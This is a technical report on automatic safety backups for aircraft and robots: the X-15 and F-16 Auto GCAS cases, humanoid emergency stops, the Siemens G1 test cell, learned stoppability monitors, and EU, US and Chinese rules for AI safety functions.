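The X-15's pilot was the backup for the MH-96, but nothing disconnected the controller automatically. The switch depended on an overloaded pilot with unreliable instruments, and the faulty controller could still move the control surfaces after he had taken over part of the steering. A Simplex system should completely disconnect the controller it takes over from, and its monitor should not rely on that controller's sensors and power supply. One crash can't show how often adaptive controllers fail, though. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that it was still the only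 aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Automatic rescue on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has an automatic backup for its human pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it does this at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

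Taking over so late makes sense because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose, and might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system can wait that long because its backup always flies the same manoeuvre, so the computer can predict how much height the manoeuvre needs.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate, the aircraft would have lost roughly another 900 feet for each second of delay.

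Lockheed Martin, in an undated count, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. The system is still in service and being upgraded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

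These rescues are the best evidence that automatic takeover works outside the laboratory. But the count leaves out failed rescues and unnecessary takeovers, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Avoiding the ground is also easier than protecting people from a robot, because the ground is mapped and doesn't move.

### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown mock dogfights under the control of machine-learning agents against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

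The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew the aircraft nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which would have left the pilots almost no time to notice and correct a mistake. A person at the controls is a weak backup for a fast machine unless something automatic acts first.

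During these flights, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. A safety filter offers the same benefit.

The flights are weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even if the same agent had flown all 21 flights, the lack of takeovers would still be consistent with a pilot having to take over in up to 13% of flights.

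### Why cutting the power makes a walking robot fall

Machinery designers have a much older backup, which is the switch that cuts the power. The standard EN 60204-1 divides stops into three categories:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | An arm loses power and its brakes clamp the joints |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | An arm slows down along its path, then loses power |
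| 2 | Stays on after the stop | An arm holds its position with its motors |

Category 0 works well for an arm bolted to the floor. Spring-loaded brakes hold the joints without power, so the arm stays still even if the software fails. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive because it becomes safe when its power is cut. But Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping partway through an action can create risks, as when an arm stops with a hot part above someone's workplace. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to move at random moments and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan.

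A walking robot falls over when it loses power, and it could fall on the person who ran over to press the emergency stop. It therefore needs an active safe state, which lasts only while the sensors, computer, motors and battery keep working.

Stopping a walking robot while its motors are still powered is also difficult, because it can topple if it brakes too hard. The time it needs to stop depends on when the command arrives. It can stop quickly if both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place first.

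### The Siemens test cell

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop they could assess with existing machinery standards. They built a work cell around a Unitree G1, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through it, covered the open side.

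A stop goes through these steps:

1. Someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, decides that the robot must stop.
3. The controller sends a wireless message in a safety protocol, which uses sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit to detect lost or damaged messages.
4. Software on the robot's own computer receives the message and tells the walking policy to stand still.
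5. The robot stays there until someone clears the cause and resets the system by hand.

If valid messages stop arriving, a timer called a watchdog runs out and the robot also stops. The G1 has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the researchers left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

They compared the cell with a standard Siemens emergency stop that cuts a machine's power. Its hourly rate of dangerous failures (PFHD) comes from the failure data of its components:

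| Part of the stop | Standard emergency stop | PFHD | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and button, which engineers can assess the same way |
| Decision | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Similar controller, which engineers can also assess |
| Reaction | Two contactors cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, onboard computer and balancing policy, with no figure |

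The system uses two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) so that one can still cut the power if the other sticks, and it checks both for faults. The total probability of a dangerous failure is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, low enough for performance level e. This figure is for the standard system, and the team has not yet calculated the failure probability of its own cell's detection and decision parts.

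The humanoid cell has no contactors to cut the power, because doing so would make the robot fall. It relies instead on a policy whose failure rate is unknown, running on an ordinary computer that isn't built for safety functions. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, and they don't claim any performance level for the whole system. A better light curtain would not help, because the system's overall failure rate can't be known while the policy's is unknown.

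The paper tentatively compares the robot's standing halt to a category 1 stop, but category 2 seems a better fit because the robot needs power to remain standing. The paper leaves the classification open until someone verifies how the G1 stops internally.

The team then cut communication in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is a good demonstration that the robot can stop safely when its link fails. But even if the trials were independent, twelve successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

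The plan also included intrusions and emergency stops while the robot was walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. Ding and colleagues report how long the robot took to stop but not how often these stops succeeded. They left reliability results, the number of false alarms and the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

### How far the robot must be from the light curtain

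Someone who walks through the light curtain keeps moving while the system reacts. The standard ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = KT + C

K is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for a hand or arm that gets partway through the curtain before the beams detect it. In millimetres, C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 millimetres, C is 128 millimetres.

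For the Siemens cell, T is made up of these times:

| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Safety input receives the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 normally, up to 192 before the watchdog acts |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, so S is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres plus C. Their total matches the sum of the longest times only if the wireless message takes its normal 39 milliseconds, but a message could take up to 192 milliseconds without triggering the watchdog. At that limit, T is 1.273 seconds and S is 2.04 metres plus C. A worst-case calculation should use the larger distance, because a person who starts 28 centimetres closer could reach the robot before it stops.

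Even 2.04 metres may be slightly too short. The watchdog limit and the longest standstill time in the table add up to 1.19 seconds, but the slowest stop after a communication loss took 1.3 seconds. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s would also cover about 14 centimetres before it reacted and another 25 while it slowed down steadily over one second. The researchers limit this problem by restricting the robot's speed and where it may walk. The formula also doesn't account for the robot falling towards the person, which could extend its reach by up to its own height.

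The longest standstill time makes up nearly 80% of T. An arm that could stop within 0.3 seconds of someone breaking the beam would need a separation distance of only 0.48 metres plus C. The humanoid's separation distance is over two metres, longer than the short side of its workspace, so a slow stop takes up a lot of factory floor. The robot's stopping time is also the least assured part of the calculation, because it depends on the balancing policy.

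### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

A stop command could arrive when the robot is leaning over a conveyor or has one foot in the air. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict from which states a G1 could stop safely. The backup is a fixed policy that brings the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a set position. For each state x, the network estimates

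V(x) = the probability that the backup reaches this pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit

This has the same purpose as the cart's stopping margin, but it uses simulated stops instead of a formula. The researchers recorded the robot carrying an object from a conveyor to another place. They then copied states from the recording into a simulator, ran the backup from each one and labelled the result safe or unsafe.

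Most states in a normal run are easy to classify, so the team took more samples from the parts of each run where the network made large errors. The network recognized 88% of unsafe states in simulation when trained on about 7,300 labelled states chosen this way, compared with 78% when trained on about the same number of evenly spaced samples. With over 12,500 evenly spaced samples, it recognized 89%.

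The user can adjust how cautious the monitor is:

| Setting | Unsafe states it recognizes | Safe states it recognizes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62% |
| Middle | 94% | 94% |
| Permissive | 82% | 99% |

At the cautious setting, the monitor would raise a false alarm in 38% of the states from which the robot could stop safely. When the researchers raised the floor's friction in simulation, one version of the monitor recognized 75% of unsafe states, down from 89%. With the higher friction, the feet gripped the floor instead of slipping slightly, so an abrupt stop could tip the robot over.

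In the test with the real robot, the monitor recognized 94% of the unsafe states and 70% of the safe ones in five new recordings. Simulated stops again determined which states counted as safe or unsafe. The 94% therefore measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator, and nobody has checked the simulator's results by stopping the real robot from the same states.

The backup is also a problem, because stopping would have ended in failure in nearly a third of the sampled states. Usually the arms hit something while the legs stood still, since the backup policy doesn't account for the robot's surroundings. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. If the monitor stopped the robot every time it approached such a state, the robot might never pick anything up. A backup that first draws the arms away from the conveyor would probably improve safety more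 than a more accurate monitor would. Sun and colleagues suggest using the monitor's results to improve the backup. They have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's switching rule.

The study argues that recognizing over 99% of unsafe states satisfies safety integrity level (SIL) 2, a grade from a related family of standards. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but a percentage of correctly classified states is not an hourly rate. If the robot entered only one unsafe state an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would miss 0.006 per hour, 6,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2. A miss would hurt someone only if the robot also had to stop at that moment, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

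Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which appeared five months later and is more careful. It describes this kind of monitor as offering "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee". To get a certifiable figure, a team would need to know how often the robot enters unsafe states, what share of those states the monitor misses on real floors, how often the monitor's computer fails, and how often the backup fails from states the monitor classifies as safe.

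### Agility's Digit 5

In September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Drawing on the company's announcement, Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You*, reports that the robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves.

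Sitting down is a sensible answer to the problem of the active safe state. A seated robot has less far to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, the robot could sit and then switch off its motors, as in a category 1 stop. But it still has to balance on the way down, and sitting may take longer than stopping upright, which would increase the separation distance.

Agility's chief business officer argues that a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots, so the company has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Agility itself claims that Digit 5 can work safely beside people. Neither Tangermann nor Claims Journal reports a safety certificate, a PFHD or an independent test of the new stopping behaviour, and the standard for balancing robots is still a draft, so no one can certify a robot against it yet. Before removing the barriers, a customer should ask how often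 the robot fails to detect a person, how often it falls while sitting down, and what happens if the battery or the balancing software fails when it is halfway to the floor.

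## Meeting the safety standards and the law

The standard for balancing robots such as Digit 5 is still a draft, but their manufacturers must still obey the law. Laws set binding aims, such as protecting people from moving parts, while standards are mostly voluntary and describe how to achieve those aims. The European Union connects the two through harmonised standards, which the European Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, the authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

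### Which standard covers which robot

The safety standard that applies depends on where the robot works and whether it needs power to stay upright. ISO counts a workplace as industrial if the public may not enter or has only restricted access.

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm in a factory | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2025 |
| Robot that helps people in a home or a shop | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014 |
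| Balancing robot in a factory or warehouse | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |

ISO 10218 sets requirements for a robot arm's safety functions, such as the emergency stop and the speed limit, including their reliability. A learned policy can plan the arm's movements as long as these functions work no matter what the policy commands. The standard does not specify how to show that a neural network, which has no component failure rates to calculate with, is reliable enough to perform a safety function itself.

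Service robots work among untrained people, including children. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, requires designers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing an unacceptable risk. Designers can either make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do. Limiting the harm is usually easier with a learned policy, as with the bath valve that cannot deliver scalding water. The standard gives no method for measuring how often a learned policy makes wrong decisions.

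ISO 25785-1 covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, when it still had to pass a wider vote among national standards bodies. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that someone drives remotely. It also doesn't cover a humanoid that greets customers in a shop. A second part will deal with installing balancing robots for a particular job.

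### When AI performs the safety function

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses the question ISO 10218 leaves open. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. The report sorts AI systems by their role:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety function.
- Level B: engineers use AI to develop the safety function.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
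- Level D: the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function.

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards miss, and no known set of methods is enough for class III. A deep network that finds people in camera images is hardly class I, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like.

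A technical report gives information and sets no requirements. A follow-up, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. Neither document is a harmonised standard, so following them doesn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU. They can still help a manufacturer justify its methods to an assessor.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

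On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that reach the EU market before that date must comply with the directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. The regulation exempts machines designed specially for temporary research use in laboratories. A company that builds a robot for its own factory has the same duties as a manufacturer that sells robots.

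The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, compile a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. It can then attach the CE marking. If no suitable standard exists, the manufacturer can use other technical solutions and show in the file that they meet the requirements.

For most machines, the manufacturer does all this without an outside assessor. The exceptions are in Annex I, where Part A has six categories that always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the six. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machines with such a system built in, but the notified body has to assess only that system.

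Part B lists products that manufacturers can assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These products include protective devices that detect people. For a learned detector, existing standards may not cover all the requirements. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that these standards only partly covered the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. Without full coverage, the manufacturer of a Part B product must also involve a notified body.

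Participants at the same meeting discussed a draft revision of the risk assessment standard ISO 12100 that would allow alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where these are impractical. According to France, this appears incompatible with the regulation, which requires physical barriers against certain mechanical hazards. A manufacturer that wants to replace a fence with a learned detector should therefore check the legal text as well as the standard.

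### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most robots run frozen networks, whose weights no longer change after training. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a frozen network that performs a safety function falls under Part A.

The best argument that a frozen network isn't self-evolving comes from recital 55, in the regulation's introductory explanation, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen network can't learn, and its output for a given input never changes. If training before the sale were enough to make a system self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning".

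But recital 55 also requires the exempt software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Nobody programmed how a trained network recognizes people, so it arguably doesn't qualify. Recital 54 lists dependence on data and opacity among the European Union's reasons for the stricter treatment, and a frozen network has both problems. The European Union also assigns products with a serious potential risk to Part A if existing methods of assessing that risk are uncertain, and freezing a network doesn't make its errors much easier to predict.

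Official guidance has not settled the dispute. The experts drafting the Commission's guide to the regulation held a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that the Commission released four chapters in November 2026, on topics such as cybersecurity and vibration. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked the editorial group's full approval in October. Even the finished guide won't be binding, so a court could read the regulation differently.

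Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that frozen networks count, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains after training ends. This is a good argument about risk, but the article cites no official decision. Intertek also sells AI assessments, so it would benefit if more systems needed them.

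The consequences for a learned person detector depend on how the manufacturer sells it:

| Detector | If frozen networks count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning after the sale | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, sold separately | Notified body | Part B: notified body until harmonised standards cover its AI |
| Frozen, built in by the arm's manufacturer | Notified body, for the detector only | Manufacturer can assess it alone |

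Oddly, under the narrow reading, the same network with the same weights could need an independent assessment when a manufacturer sells it separately, but not when it comes inside an arm. A manufacturer that relies on this reading risks having to withdraw its machines if the authorities disagree. Consulting a notified body before finishing the design would be safer.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, also applies, and its strictest product rules cover high-risk systems. To count as high-risk, AI in a machine must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must belong to a category that requires third-party assessment. Products that can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards still meet the second condition. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes a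 UK government memorandum stating that products outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation don't qualify as high-risk. The dispute over frozen networks therefore also affects whether the high-risk rules cover a detector built into a robot arm.

These AI Act rules were due to apply to machinery directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, ends that direct application. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, logging, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers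 can rely on those for the AI Act.

The case for the change is that, without it, two laws would have covered the same component. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another. Businesses in Northern Ireland told the UK government that their main concern was complying with several sets of rules. The government expects few machines to meet the high-risk conditions now, so the immediate savings may be small too.

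The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until the delegated act applies. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation argues that standards can't fill this gap, because they can explain a legal requirement but not create one. It also fears that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component until systems like the forklift's fall outside it.

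The gap is smaller than it appears from the example. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all such products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have protected the driver any sooner even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation also requires self-evolving safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer or user to keep the data for a year. The forklift needs such a record only if a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The new definition of a safety component still covers the forklift's braking system, because the system is meant to prevent injury.

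The unions have a stronger case when they say that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment became law, state that these let companies meet both laws within a single compliance framework. Moving machinery was therefore not the only way to prevent double assessments. Whether workers lose protection will depend on how completely the delegated act reproduces the AI Act's requirements and whether it is ready on time.

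### The United States and China

The American national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 adopts ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, and no federal law requires an independent assessment before a company sells an industrial robot. Workplace safety law puts the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots and instead applies general rules on guarding machines and on locking out their power during maintenance, when several of the early robot deaths happened.

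A "general duty clause" also requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use a voluntary standard such as R15.06 as evidence that an industry recognized a hazard and knew how to reduce it. An American factory that replaces a fence with a learned detector must therefore judge for itself whether the detector is good enough, often from the seller's figures. The factory can ask for an independent assessment in the purchase contract.

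China is developing standards specifically for humanoids. A technical committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for them in early 2026. The framework covers computing, components, complete robots and applications, with a separate branch for safety and ethics. It is a plan for standards to be written, so it doesn't give manufacturers a stopping distance or failure rate to test against. Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended. A buyer told that a humanoid meets a Chinese standard should check whether that standard is mandatory and whether it covers safety.

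### Two arms with different stops

Suppose two manufacturers sell the same factory arm in the EU, with the same learned policy planning its movements. The first uses a conventional laser scanner to detect people and a certified safety controller to stop the arm. The second uses cameras and a frozen neural network to detect people and trigger the stop.

For the first cell, the safety argument can assume that the policy does the worst thing possible, such as moving the arm towards someone at full speed with its heaviest load as they enter. If detecting the person and stopping the arm take 0.5 seconds in total, the formula used for the Siemens light curtain requires the scanner to detect people at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus the allowance for an outstretched hand. The safety controller must also enforce the speed limit, because the arm could take longer to stop if the policy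 exceeded it. If the policy can't change the speed limit or the scanner's settings, the manufacturer can argue for level D of TR 5469.

The stop doesn't cover every hazard. A policy could throw a part out of the cell before anyone enters, so the manufacturer may need a stronger gripper, a screen or a lower speed limit. The AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, even if they have another purpose. The European Commission's example is an AI system that times a lift's doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. A motion policy might meet that definition if the other protections don't stop its errors from endangering people. Even then, the policy wouldn't make the first arm high-risk, because industrial arms are not in Annex I.

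In the second cell, the network is part of the safety function, which is level A. The Commission's draft guidelines give an almost identical system as an example of a safety component. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the system's cameras and computer, but the network can also miss a person when all the hardware is working.

If people enter the cell 20 times an hour and the network misses one entry in 10,000, it misses 0.002 entries an hour. That is about 4,500 times the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour that one route in ISO 10218 allows. To meet the limit, the network could miss only one entry in 45 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 135 million entries without a miss. Checking several images of each person helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a jacket that blends into the background in one image will probably do so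 in the next.

The technical files therefore need different evidence:

| | Laser scanner | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The manufacturer | A notified body for the detector, unless frozen networks don't count |
| Evidence of reliability | Failure rates of the components, measured stopping times | The same, plus the rate of missed people in each important condition |
| Training data | Not needed for the stop | Sources, labelling, known gaps and separation from the test data |
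| Limits of use | Speed, load and scanner settings | The same, plus lighting, clothing, posture and camera positions |
| After retraining | Check that the new policy can't bypass the stop or create new hazards | Repeat the detection tests and ask the notified body to review the change |

Both files also need the risk assessment, the drawings, the list of standards and the test reports. Authorities can ask for the source code of safety software, but they will learn little from it about the learned detector. The European Union defines source code as something humans can understand, and a million network weights hardly fit that definition. The account of the data and the tests is more useful for judging the detector.

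The second manufacturer could avoid much of this work by keeping the laser scanner for the stop and using the network only to slow the arm earlier, so that it stops less often. The safety argument would then be the same as for the first cell. The sales brochure would have to describe the network's role consistently with this, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a system's intended purpose depends partly on promotional material. A claim that "AI keeps your workers safe" could turn the network back into a safety component. The manufacturer could also buy a detector that a notified body has already assessed. The arm then wouldn't need recertification just because it contains the detector, but the manufacturer would still have to check that the detector suits the cell.

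A customer might later retrain the detector on images of its own staff. This counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it increases a risk enough to require new protective devices and changes to the machine's safety controls. The customer then takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. The risk assessment has to cover software updates the manufacturer foresees, so the original file should state who may retrain the detector, with what data, and which tests the new version must pass before the arm runs again.
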